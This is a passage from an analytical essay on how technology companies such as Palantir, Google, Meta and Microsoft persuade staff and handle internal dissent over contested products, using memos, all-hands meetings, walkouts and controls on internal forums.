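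SiliconANGLE's *Facebook creates a chatbot to help employees deal with criticism* (2019) gives the example of a relative who asks how Facebook handles hate speech. According to the Times, the chatbot, Liam, suggested answering that the company consulted experts, had hired more moderators and was developing AI to spot hate speech. Liam also referred employees to statistics in a company report on enforcement.

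There is a reasonable case for this, since someone who works on Facebook's payment system has no particular reason to know its hate speech policy, and an accurate summary is better than a guess. But most of the suggested points describe the company's efforts, and a critical relative would probably want to know how much hate speech stayed online. An engineer with her own worry would also have received an answer designed to satisfy a relative. Employees who recite such answers may also persuade themselves.

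### Six arguments and how to test them

Different companies use the same arguments. Google's leaders called Maven small and non-offensive, and in 2026 they cited the "consensus" among their rivals and said Google's principles hadn't changed. Each argument includes a factual claim that could be checked against evidence.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undermine it |
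|---|---|---|
| The project is small | Spending and the number of users stay near the figures staff heard | Renewals, new customers, or sales forecasts of rapid growth |
| The use is defensive | Usage records show the customer protecting people or equipment | The customer uses the output to choose whom to attack or arrest |
| It is lawful | A stated legal basis, published assessments, favourable rulings | Missing paperwork that the law requires, or adverse rulings |
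| Others would do it | A rival has a comparable product and is willing to sell it | The customer says no other supplier could do the work |
| Our values have not changed | Earlier commitments would have allowed the same project | The company once refused this work on principle |
| We do more good inside | The customer dropped or changed a harmful practice at the company's request | The company can name no such change, or has no say over use |

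Leaders may make a true argument that doesn't address the objection. A project can be legal but still cruel, or start small and lead to something the employees building it would never have joined. Some of the arguments are also hard to reconcile. If a rival would do exactly the same work, the company does no special good by doing it instead. Leaders who argue both that a rival would do the work anyway and that the company does good by doing it need to show that the rival would do it worse.

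### Palantir's immigration contract

On 11 April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build a system called ImmigrationOS. In the wiki, Palantir listed three tasks: helping officers decide whom to pursue, tracking people who left the country voluntarily, and planning the logistics of detention and removal.

Palantir told staff that the work would last about six months and produce prototypes, and that any longer engagement was "TBD". This description was fair at the time but soon went out of date. ICE renewed the contract in September, bringing its value to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reported that in late October Palantir started work for a second immigration agency, which handles citizenship and work-permit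 applications. By early 2026 deportation officers had ELITE, a Palantir app for finding people to deport, on their phones. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) still called the ICE contract a "pilot".

The project's $60 million equals only about 2% of Palantir's 2024 revenue. AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by a Quaker campaign group, puts ICE's total awards to Palantir at $435 million from 2011 to June 2026. But objectors cared less about the price than about what the customer would do with the software, as with the $9 million that Greene quoted for Maven.

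Palantir told employees that the software would increase the focus on "the most serious criminals" and could improve "the safety of all involved in enforcement actions". 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes an app that fills a map with potential targets, opens a dossier on each and scores how reliable the person's address is. 404 Media reported that ICE used the app to decide which neighbourhoods to raid. Palantir replied in its letter that the app is for finding specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and not for picking out places where many migrants live. The user guide shows what officers can do with the app, and Palantir's reply describes its intended use. Records of actual searches could show whether ICE used it to choose neighbourhoods. Palantir's software logs every interaction, but neither the company nor ICE has published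 such records.

Palantir's argument that its work was lawful rested partly on its assurance to staff that it was working with ICE on privacy documents. These included privacy impact assessments, in which an agency explains what personal data a system uses and how it protects them. About 17 months later, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reported that the government had never published the legally required assessment for ELITE. One deportation officer told Loftus that new recruits could open the app before clearing their background checks. These failures were the government's and don't show that Palantir broke the law, but Palantir had offered its staff a safeguard that it couldn't deliver alone, much as DeepMind's managers gave assurances about a contract they didn't control.

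The description of the data also changed. In the wiki, Palantir referred to leads "based on existing law enforcement datasets". ELITE's address scores also draw on data from the Department of Health and Human Services. In October 2026, *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reported that ICE had given Palantir voter data, which the company was preparing to enter into a surveillance tool it had built for the agency. Palantir says that data-sharing agreements and the Privacy Act govern what departments share with one another, so the sharing may be legal. Even so, an engineer who accepted the project based on the wiki's description would have good reason to reconsider it.

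Palantir did not argue in the wiki that others would do the work if it refused, and that argument would have been hard to make. It told staff that ICE's own replacement for an earlier Palantir system had attracted only a small fraction of that system's nearly 3,700 users after five years of development. CorpWatch's *Palantir Documents Expose How Trump Administration Tracks Migrants for Deportation* (2025) quotes ICE's reason for awarding the new contract without competition: "No other vendor could meet these timeframes". An agency has to write something like this to skip competitive bidding, so ICE may have exaggerated, but the statement suggests that a refusal by Palantir would at least have delayed ICE.

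### What Palantir told staff about its values

During Donald Trump's first presidency, Palantir refused to work directly with ICE's deportation arm. In an undated public statement, Palantir said it served only the investigations arm, which pursued crimes such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. Courtney Bowman, its director of privacy and civil liberties, explained the distinction to Amnesty International in 2020. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he wrote that Palantir shared Amnesty's concern about serious human rights violations against migrants and "disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S."

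Palantir was fairly open with its staff about the reversal. In a section of the wiki headed "What has changed?", the company wrote that it would now support the deportation arm with work "substantially distinct from our historical scope". Its reasons were that the public wanted more enforcement and that Palantir had become "a more mature partner for ICE". It referred readers to its older question sheets for background but did not repeat why it had previously stayed away. That omission matters because neither reason addresses the old concern about disproportionate enforcement. Public demand for more deportations doesn't make such enforcement less likely, and may make it more likely.

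In its 2026 letter, Palantir told EFF that negotiation of the contract "began under the Biden administration" and that the work showed a continued commitment. The wiki supports that date, since it shows ICE's investigators asking about commercial software for their own work in late 2024. But by Palantir's account, the plan had grown to cover the whole agency by March 2025, influenced by the new administration's priorities. The statement to EFF is therefore accurate but misleading about the deportation work, which is what people objected to.

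Some employees decided that Palantir's values had changed. Brianna Katherine Martin, a government strategist, resigned in May 2025 over the expansion. She wrote that for most of her time there she had found how Palantir dealt with the weight of its capabilities "refreshing, transparent, and conscionable". That March, the company had also removed from its code of conduct a specific pledge not to take part in unfair treatment based on race or national origin. A person familiar with the change told the reporters that the company made it in response to Trump's orders on diversity and that it had nothing to do with ICE.

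### The privacy team as advocate

Palantir mainly argued that it could do more good by taking part, and its privacy team was central to that argument. In the wiki, the company told staff that the team would stay in close contact with the project's engineers, look for new concerns and help to reduce risks. Bowman also defended the work in public. He had explained in 2020 why Palantir stayed away from deportations, and in 2026 he wrote to EFF that "the answer is not to flee from complex problems".

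Privacy specialists can make good advocates because they understand the software and can answer detailed questions. Bowman's letter is more specific than most corporate replies. But the same team has to find faults in the work it defends. An engineer who discovered that ICE was misusing ELITE would probably report it to that team, whose head had already told the public that Palantir built the tool responsibly. Nothing published shows that the team has suppressed a concern, but admitting a serious fault would be harder for it than for a team that had never taken a public position.

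The argument also depends on Palantir having some influence over what ICE does. Bowman wrote that the company regularly turns down work, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, told WIRED that he had "pulled things" that violated Palantir's code of conduct. Neither gave an example involving ICE. In July 2025 Palantir had told Amnesty that it was "not an oversight authority" for the executive branch. If so, its influence comes mainly from design features such as the log of searches, and a log prevents abuse only if someone with authority reads it and acts. EFF complained that Palantir had answered a broad question about ICE's capabilities with "a narrow denial about a single database".

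Palantir warned its staff in the wiki that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that some risks came with the decision to take part at all. Few companies are this frank in an internal defence, and employees who expect failures may watch for them more closely. But Palantir didn't say how many failures, or which kind, would make it stop, so it could treat any failure as one it had already accounted for. According to the Inquirer, some employees did discuss whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE used the software for extrajudicial actions.

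### Bosworth's memo on growth

Andrew Bosworth, then a Facebook vice-president and later Meta's chief technology officer, was much blunter about harm in a June 2016 memo, which BuzzFeed News published in March 2018. He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, and that "maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools". He still concluded that anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good". In his view, this justified the company's work on growth, including its questionable ways of importing users' contacts.

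After the leak, Bosworth said he didn't agree with the memo and hadn't when he wrote it. He said he had meant to provoke a discussion, and that the debate that followed had improved Facebook's products. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it.

Bosworth was open about the harms, and colleagues argued with him. But a provocation from a senior executive is risky because junior staff can't easily tell it from policy. Someone on the growth team who had found that a feature exposed people to stalkers could reasonably have concluded from the memo that leaders knew about such harms and had accepted them. The disavowal came almost two years later, too late to correct that impression.

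### The Trustworthy Computing memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed all full-time employees about what he called Trustworthy Computing. His main instruction was that whenever new features competed with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The memo was also partly an advertisement for .NET, the company's new software platform. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text with a scornful introduction. Gates had praised a change to the email program Outlook as a good example of security work, and The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation.

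Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Gates's Trustworthy Computing initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, but thought its chances were better because it came from the top. In late 2001, before the memo, the .NET team of between one and two thousand people had stopped development to look for security flaws. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that senior managers approved a similar plan for Windows that December. The memo therefore didn't cause the Windows stoppage by itself, but Lipner credited the wider initiative with extending the effort to every development group.

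In the last week of January, Microsoft trained 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions in a hall of about 950 seats. From 1 February until the end of March they worked only on security. They listed the ways an attacker might get in, reviewed code and tried to break their own product, and an individual developer had to sign off each file. Teams on other products, including Office and SQL Server, stopped development for one to two months each between March and the summer. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) put the cost at more than $100 million over six months, most of it from halting development. eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push* reported that Microsoft also delayed its next server version of Windows and a test version of SQL Server.

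Microsoft changed its products by switching off features that many customers didn't need and giving others fewer privileges, so that an attacker who broke into them could do less damage. By Microsoft's own count, it issued 9 critical or important security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. The company chose this measure and rated the bulletins itself, but the drop is large and fits the design changes. Microsoft later made the work routine, and *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes security tasks for each phase of development.

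After Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials in 2023, a federal review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", in a passage quoted in Schneier's (2024) *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. According to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*, the board found that the company no longer gave security the priority that Gates's memo had required.

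Gates used much the same means as the other executives, including a memo to everyone, a slogan and some flattering examples. Unlike the other companies, Microsoft also paid its staff to look for faults and delayed products while they did so. His rule also gave programmers something to quote to a manager who wanted to release a product too early. Palantir gave its employees reasons to accept the ICE work but no comparable rule, and Facebook's chatbot only gave staff things to say.

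Gates had an easier task. Security flaws were driving customers away, and no group of employees objected on moral grounds to fixing them, whereas Palantir would have lost revenue by giving up the ICE contract. But Palantir could have kept the contract and still done something similar, by holding back ELITE until ICE published the privacy assessment and having its engineers find out in the meantime how often the app gave officers the wrong address.

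## All-hands meetings and employee walkouts

Gates's memo and Palantir's wiki made each company's case in writing. At an all-hands meeting, executives have to make the case in person, and employees can ask about anything the documents left out. How much employees learn depends largely on who chooses the questions. Those who don't get an acceptable answer may walk out, as about 20,000 people at Google did in November 2018.

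The historian Margaret O'Mara told The Outline that the practice of executives making themselves available to the whole workforce began at Hewlett-Packard, when its founders still ran the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started a weekly meeting called TGIF in 1999, when the staff still fitted into one room. They meant it to let employees raise concerns with management, according to Slashdot's *Google Cancels Weekly All-Hands Meetings Amid Growing Workplace Tensions*.

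### How a question reaches an executive

In a typical session, employees submit questions and their colleagues vote on them. An organiser or a program may then merge or reword the popular ones before an executive answers, and the person who asked might not get to reply. An objection can be lost at any of these stages.

For years Google used an internal tool called Dory. According to Google, people attending an event could post questions, and vote and comment on each other's. Some sessions had no Dory page, and where there was one, the organisers set when it opened and closed. That timing alone can exclude a question, for example if news of a contract breaks after the page has closed.

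Executives can't easily skip a popular question when everyone can see the votes for it. *Google has yet another 'heated' all-hands grilling CEO Sundar Pichai* (Lodewick, 2022) describes a meeting at which employees had voted up questions about spending cuts. Pichai had to explain why Google was limiting travel and entertainment budgets, and told staff that they "shouldn't always equate fun with money".

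But voting favours questions that affect everybody. Suppose the coastguard engineer asks whether the software misses small boats after dark. Her question would probably lose to ones about pay and travel, because few of her colleagues know enough to see why it matters. Voting therefore works better for moral dissent, which thousands of people may share, than for a risk report that only one team understands.

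In April 2024 Google replaced Dory with Ask, an AI tool that combines similar questions into summaries. Employees can still read the original questions, but they can vote only on the summaries, and executives answer those. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, relays complaints from anonymous employees that the summaries soften questions. One said that executives were trying to "avoid engaging with any specifics". Google denied that Ask softened questions and said it reduced repetition. A spokesperson said that fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question in 2023, and that the number of people asking and voting had doubled since the change.

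Both sides may be right. Ten questions about layoffs probably need merging, and higher turnout is welcome, though it doesn't show that the summaries are faithful. A summary most easily loses the details that make a vague answer difficult, such as a date or a customer's name. Another employee thought the wording hardly mattered because executives had been dodging questions for years. If so, the remedy would be to let employees ask follow-up questions. Google went further at the 2018 Maven debates by putting an informed opponent on stage.

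### Leaks and the narrowing of the meetings

Pichai cut TGIF to once a month in November 2019 and gave employees three reasons by email. The first was a "coordinated effort" to leak the conversations after every meeting, which he said had made it harder to speak candidly, according to Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*. Engadget's *Google scales back town hall meetings following leaks* (2019) reported his other two reasons, that mixing product news with other issues served neither well and that too few people were watching. The share of staff who watched had fallen from 80% to 25% over a decade, partly because the company had grown.

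TGIF would now be "focused on product and business strategy", according to the email quoted by NDTV, and separate town halls would cover workplace issues. The falling audience is a good reason to change a meeting, but Google made the change after two years of staff protests. The split also gave the meetings' organisers a new way to turn questions away, since at either meeting they could tell an engineer who objects to a military contract that the subject belongs at the other.

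Facebook's weekly meetings were once fairly open too. Zuckerberg took many questions live on Fridays and others from an advance poll, according to Business Insider's *Facebook uses a poll to pick which questions Zuck answers*. By January 2025 the company, now called Meta, had dropped the live questions. 404 Media reported from a recording that employees voted beforehand and Zuckerberg addressed the "main themes". He said some subjects were "value-destroying for me to talk about", so he would not discuss them. RetailWire adds that Meta turned off comments on the livestream and warned staff that it would skip questions whose answers would be "unproductive" if leaked. For the first time, employees couldn't see which questions had the most votes.

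Leaks are a real problem for executives, who can't discuss a negotiation or a lawsuit frankly with 70,000 people if a newspaper will print their words that evening. But Meta's restrictions didn't solve it, since the recording of this meeting leaked. Of the changes, hiding the votes hurt employees most. Someone who sees that 3,000 colleagues share her worry may be readier to raise it with her manager.

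### Palantir's video and its unofficial session

In early 2026, after federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse in Minneapolis, a Palantir employee wrote on Slack that staff needed "an understanding of our involvement here". After a missile hit an Iranian elementary school on 28 February, another asked whether Palantir had been involved and, if so, what it was doing to prevent a repeat. Employees complained to WIRED that such feedback now met "philosophical soliloquies and redirection", according to *Palantir staff reportedly question company’s commitment to civil liberties* (Nusca, 2026).

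Karp answered the concern about ICE with a prerecorded video nearly an hour long. A recording ensures that everyone hears the same words and lets the speaker correct mistakes before it goes out, but viewers couldn't ask Karp to clarify a vague answer.

That February, two team leads at Palantir organised a very different session without the leaders of the privacy and civil liberties team. One speaker, a member of that team who had worked on the ICE contract, called it "very rogue" and said Bowman, the team's head, didn't know about the three hours set aside that week to talk to product staff. Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps* quotes at length from WIRED's account of a recording.

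Employees asked whether ICE agents could delete the software's audit logs, whether agents could build harmful workflows without Palantir's help, and what the most malicious possible use would be. The privacy specialist replied that "a sufficiently malicious customer" was "basically impossible to prevent at the moment". Palantir could only audit what had happened and take legal action if the customer had broken the contract.

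That answer is much more useful to an engineer than the wiki's general warning of failures, because it identifies a weakness (the safeguards work only after the harm) and shows the people who build the product where they might improve it. It came in response to live questions, and the absence of senior managers may also have helped. But an employee told the group that Karp "really wants to do this" and that attempts to redirect him had been "largely unsuccessful", which could persuade listeners that further objections were pointless.

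The recording suggests that some of the privacy team took the risks seriously enough to explain them without permission, but had little power over the contract. This supports a narrower criticism than the one made by Techdirt, a fierce critic of Palantir, which concludes that the team exists for show. Palantir could have had the benefit of the session without the secrecy by asking Bowman's team to hold it officially and by passing the faults that came up to the engineers.

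### Meta's recording of its own staff

Meta's contested product in 2026 was made partly from its employees' own work. In April the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a program that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks on US employees' computers and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to teach AI models how people use computers, including how they choose from dropdown menus. Internal materials showed the program collecting data across more than 200 applications and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

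An engineering manager asked on the internal forum how to opt out. Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a company laptop. Another employee told him that his "callousness" was concerning.

Zuckerberg defended the program at an all-hands meeting on 30 April, according to a recording quoted in Common Dreams (2026). He argued that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's engineers were on average more intelligent than the people it could hire for such tasks. He said rivals without thousands of strong engineers couldn't match this. He also said that "no human is looking at or watching what people are doing", and promised that Meta would not use the data for surveillance or to judge performance.

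The first argument, that employees were unusually good teachers, is a plausible reason for Meta to want the data, and it may have flattered some listeners. But it didn't address many employees' fear that they were training their own replacements. Days earlier, the company had announced plans to lay off about 10% of its staff. On 20 May, when about 8,000 people began to learn they had lost their jobs, colleagues taped fliers to office walls urging people to sign a petition against the program. The petition had more than 1,000 signatures by then and about 1,500 by early June.

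Meta partly relented on 2 June. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026) reported that Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in Meta's AI division, told staff in a memo that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. DIGIT says that those eligible included remote workers with bandwidth problems, since the program had been using up home internet allowances as well as laptop batteries. Kasriel wrote that Meta remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review". The petitioners still demanded that Meta scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

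The protections failed within weeks. On 18 June Meta learned that the collected data was open to everyone in the company. According to Outlook Business (2026), an employee filed a SEV, Meta's name for a high-priority incident report, and a first patch didn't fix the fault. Meta suspended the program on 22 June. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data, though a spokesperson said that Meta had no indication so far of improper access (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026).

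Zuckerberg may have described the company's intentions accurately when he said that nobody was looking at the recordings, but he could not promise that nobody would be able to. Employees had warned that the recordings could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. This part of their protest was a risk report, but they raised it alongside objections to surveillance and job losses, and Meta responded by adding a pause button.

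One incident report then got the program suspended within days, which the petition hadn't done in two months. The report described a specific fault and went to people whose job was to fix such faults. The petition may still have helped, since an unpopular program is easier to suspend. By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, a little over 2% of the staff before the layoffs. The program was still suspended, and Meta had said that taking part would be optional if it came back, as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reported. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

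Bosworth admitted in a June memo that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of explaining its wider AI reorganisation, which moved thousands of people into a new division. According to Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era*, the remedies included better office kitchens and more money for events and travel. Meta also limited managers to about 20 direct reports and let engineers in the new division apply for other jobs, which at least changed something they had complained about. The company mostly stood by the reorganisation itself and seemed to assume that staff would have accepted it if Meta had explained it better.

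### The Google walkout of November 2018

A walkout lets employees respond to management without going through a question tool. In late October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. On 1 November, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors in some 50 cities walked out.

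The organisers had five main demands. They wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which requires employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to end unequal pay and opportunity. They asked for a public report on sexual harassment and a safe, anonymous way to report misconduct. Their fifth demand was for an employee representative on the board and for the chief diversity officer to report directly to Pichai.

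Pichai didn't try to stop the walkout, and he apologised for how Google had handled sexual harassment cases in the past. A week later he made arbitration optional for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised to report on investigations in more detail. In February 2019 Google ended forced arbitration in all disputes with full-time employees. Belfield credits the walkout with contributing to this change. It did less for contractors, who had also walked out, and Google never gave employees a seat on the board.

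The walkout seems to have worked partly because Google could drop its arbitration rule without losing a customer. The objection was also hard to argue with, and nobody in management was going to defend the Rubin payment at TGIF as Greene had defended Maven.

Two of the organisers later accused Google of punishing them. In April 2019 Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote to colleagues that two months after the walkout her managers had told her she would be demoted and lose half her team. She wrote that complaining to human resources had made things worse, and that Google reversed the demotion, "at least on paper", only after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker, who had argued against Maven on stage, said Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. The Verge published their full message in *Two Google employees say management is punishing them for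 organizing walkout*.

Google replied that it investigates all allegations of retaliation and that there had been none here. It said that employees commonly receive new assignments as business needs change. That is true of any large company, and it makes retaliation hard to prove. Stapleton's account is more detailed than the denial, and the reversal of her demotion suggests that it wasn't a pressing business need. The timing is weaker evidence in Whittaker's case, because her role changed about five months after the walkout, just after Google disbanded an AI ethics council that employees had criticised. Both women left Google that summer.

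The organisers had also collected 350 stories during the walkout, and they saw a pattern of people who reported misconduct being "punished, sidelined, and pushed out". People who submit such stories are not a random sample of employees. But colleagues who read the message had reason to hesitate before protesting, whether or not Google had meant to punish anyone. Some continued anyway, and at Alphabet's shareholder meeting in June 2019, one employee said that if she lost her job within a year, "five others will be here to fill this spot" (Fortune, 2019).

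No later protest at Google has approached the size of the 2018 walkout. On 16 July 2026, nearly 100 employees gathered outside the headquarters to deliver a petition about layoffs signed by more than 4,500 people. TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) reports that they asked Google to offer voluntary departures before dismissing anyone and to guarantee severance terms. The petition drew over four times as many signatures as that spring's letter against classified military work. Employees were evidently still willing to sign petitions, at least when their own jobs were at stake, but few came in person.

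### Facebook's virtual walkout of June 2020

On 1 June 2020, hundreds of Facebook employees refused to work in protest at Mark Zuckerberg's decision to leave up a post by President Trump. Trump had written "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" in late May, during the unrest that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Twitter had hidden the same message behind a warning. Most of the protesting employees were at home because of the pandemic, and they set automatic email replies explaining why they weren't working. They wanted Facebook to act on the post and change the policy that had allowed it.

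Facebook said it would not make participants use their paid leave. Zuckerberg moved the weekly question session up to the next day and defended his decision at length, arguing that the post didn't break Facebook's rules on inciting violence. He didn't reverse the decision. At least one engineer resigned publicly.

Three days after the session, he told staff that Facebook would review its policies on threats of state force and consider labeling posts as an alternative to leaving them up or taking them down. At the end of June, the company announced that it would label posts that broke its rules but that it kept up as newsworthy. By then large advertisers had joined a boycott over hate speech, so the new policy can't be attributed to the walkout alone. But he had promised the review before most of the advertisers acted, so that promise is easier to attribute to the staff.

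Like the Google walkout, the Facebook protest won employees a rule change but no say in future decisions. Both took place when specialists were scarce and Silicon Valley was hiring. Meta's employees gathered more signatures in 2026 than Facebook had protesters in 2020, but they were organising during mass layoffs.

### Mandatory anti-union meetings

Some American employers require staff to attend meetings during working hours at which managers or consultants argue against joining a union. Labour lawyers call these captive-audience meetings. Employees can close the livestream of TGIF, Google's all-hands meeting, but they may face discipline for leaving a captive-audience meeting, and the employer doesn't have to take questions there.

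In November 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections in most private companies, ruled that employers may not require workers to attend meetings about the employer's views on unionization. The case concerned Amazon warehouses on Staten Island, and the ruling overturned a 1948 precedent. Employers could still hold the meetings if they announced the subject in advance, made attendance voluntary and kept no record of who came. Amazon said it would appeal.

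The law has been unsettled since. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew an earlier memo that had called the meetings unlawful. President Trump's appointees gained a majority on the Board that December, which put the ruling at risk. About a dozen states have passed their own bans, but in September 2025 a federal judge blocked the one in California, where Google and Meta have their headquarters. Even where these rules are in force, they would probably not protect an engineer who skipped a compulsory meeting about a military contract, because they mostly cover meetings about unions, politics and religion.

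Union elections are useful for studying this kind of persuasion because a secret vote should reflect what workers want better than a show of hands in front of their boss. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, found in *No Holds Barred* (2009) that employers held mandatory meetings in 89% of the campaigns she studied. Her information came from union organisers, who may have overstated how common the meetings were.

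Comparing how often unions win with and without such meetings is a poor way to measure the meetings' effect, because the employers who hold them differ from those who don't. The few who hold none may not mind a union, and they probably also avoid threats and dismissals, so a simple comparison would count the effect of those other tactics as an effect of the meetings. The comparison could also understate the meetings' effect if employers campaign hardest where the union is strongest. It also leaves out campaigns that frighten off so many supporters that the union gives up before the vote, since no election takes place.

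Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following the same workers over time. For *Union Representation Elections* (1976), Julius Getman, Stephen Goldberg and Jeanne Herman interviewed workers before and after the campaigns in 31 elections. Workers' earlier attitudes and intentions correctly predicted about four votes in five, and the researchers concluded that campaigns mattered little. But William Dickens reanalysed their data in 1983 and estimated that company campaigns moved enough votes to change the result of many elections, because so many are close.

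Dickens's analysis covers whole campaigns, in which employers also used letters, private talks with supervisors and sometimes threats, so it can't isolate the effect of the meetings. The data are also half a century old and come from workers deciding about their own pay and conditions. Still, both analyses are consistent with the idea that most people keep the view they started with and employers win by swaying the undecided.

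## Controls on internal forums, mail and records

Undecided employees judge a disputed product partly by what their colleagues seem to think of it. In a company of thousands, they infer this from message boards, group emails and vote counts. The company sets the rules for these, so without making any argument about the product, it can change the rules and alter what employees think their colleagues believe. Executives usually change the rules for another reason, such as stopping abuse or leaks, and the effect on opinion may be accidental.

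### How doubters lose sight of one another

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt something and each wrongly thinks that few others share the doubt. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton University students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. Applying this to software companies is an inference, but pluralistic ignorance can arise wherever people hide a doubt and colleagues take their silence for agreement.

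Suppose 20 engineers work on the coastguard software, and 12 of them doubt that it works after dark. Two have said so. The other ten would speak up only if they knew that at least five colleagues agreed with them. Each of the ten knows of only two, so they all keep quiet, and their silence makes the doubt look rare even though most of the team shares it.

Suppose the team now has a message board that counts votes. One of the two open doubters posts about the problem, and three of the silent ten click a thumbs-up, which takes less courage than speaking at a meeting. The other seven can now see that there are five doubters, so they speak, and then the three voters speak too. If the company hides the vote count, all ten stay quiet, even though nobody has threatened them or changed their minds about the software.

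A message board can also make a team look more divided than it is, as it would if the two open doubters were the team's only doubters but posted every day.

### Google's forum rules

Google had good reason to moderate its message boards. In 2017 employees fought online over a memo by an engineer, James Damore, criticising the company's diversity policies. Google fired him, and people on different sides of its internal disputes took legal action. Engadget's *Google hopes to quell internal fighting with new rules* (2018) reported that the company then barred employees from retaliating against one another by doxxing, or publishing someone's personal details so that others can harass them.

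In August 2019 Google issued broader community guidelines. *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019) quotes the company's view that sharing ideas helps to build community but "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" does not. A spokesperson cited "a year of increased incivility" and said employees wanted clearer rules. Google appointed moderators but did not ban political conversation outright (Axios, *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines*, 2019). The guidelines, as quoted by the human-resources association SHRM, let the company close a forum or stop individuals from posting in it or reading it. Business Insider reported that staff also got a button for flagging any post as inappropriate or confidential.

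Moderation can lead more people to speak. Someone who receives abuse for every post will eventually stop posting, and her colleagues will then underestimate how many people share her view. The abuse continued after 2019. In 2020, the human-resources news site HRKatha reported that Google employees were flagging more posts for racism and abuse, and that the company would require owners of discussion groups to moderate their groups.

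A company that sells to governments can't easily separate politics from work. Unlike an argument about an election, which is plainly a distraction, an argument about Project Maven concerned both politics and Google's own product, so a moderator could have treated it as politics or as work. HR Dive noted that Google supported open discussion in the guidelines but warned against misleading statements about its products. The warning protects colleagues from ill-informed attacks on their work, but it could also deter an engineer with a sound suspicion, because she often can't prove a fault until someone with more access investigates.

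In 2024, Google took a more direct step to change what staff could see. Memegen, a message board that two of its engineers created in 2010, lets employees post captioned pictures, often mocking the company. During all-hands meetings, employees used it to react to executives as they spoke, and the votes served as an informal poll. The New York Times' *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* reported that Google would remove the thumbs-down button and the figures showing how popular posts were. Employees had been arguing about the war in Gaza and voting down posts they disagreed with, which made those posts hard to find. Google's moderators considered coordinated down-voting a "bullying tactic". The company also cited feedback from employees that the figures made the board feel too competitive.

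Removing the thumbs-down button keeps a lone doubter visible, because a hostile group can no longer bury an unpopular post. But hiding the vote counts prevents readers from telling whether a post has ten supporters or ten thousand. Google could have removed the button and kept the counts. One employee wrote that the changes would "kill Memegen", and that this was the point. More than 8,000 colleagues liked the post, a number the new design would have hidden. Executives could fairly reply that 8,000 people were less than 5% of the workforce, and that those who vote on memes may not be typical of the rest.

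Google employees were still posting criticism on Memegen in May 2026, when one shared a meme mocking the company's AI products while Google was presenting them at its annual conference (404 Media, 2026).

Laura Nolan thought Google closed mailing lists and its internal social network because of what it had learned from Maven. She told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company had started to "crack down on internal communication". She had already resigned over Maven, so she presumably heard about much of this from people who stayed. Google may also have had other motives. If she means Currents, a social network for workplaces, Google withdrew it from all its business customers too, which it would hardly have needed to do just to hinder its own organisers. Google (2023) said that it wanted to concentrate on community features that worked better with its other products.

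The closures matter even if Google had innocent reasons for them. An employee on a large mailing list reads messages from strangers, including some who disagree with her friends, whereas in a private chat group she hears only from people someone chose to invite.

### Microsoft's email filter

In May 2025 Microsoft employees found that emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza" were disappearing or arriving late. Biddle (2025), in *Microsoft Says It’s Censoring Employee Emails Containing the Word “Palestine”*, reported that a handful of keywords had this effect. Windows Central, in *Microsoft blocks employees from sending emails that mention “Palestine” or “Gaza”*, reported that the block was temporary and covered both subject lines and message text.

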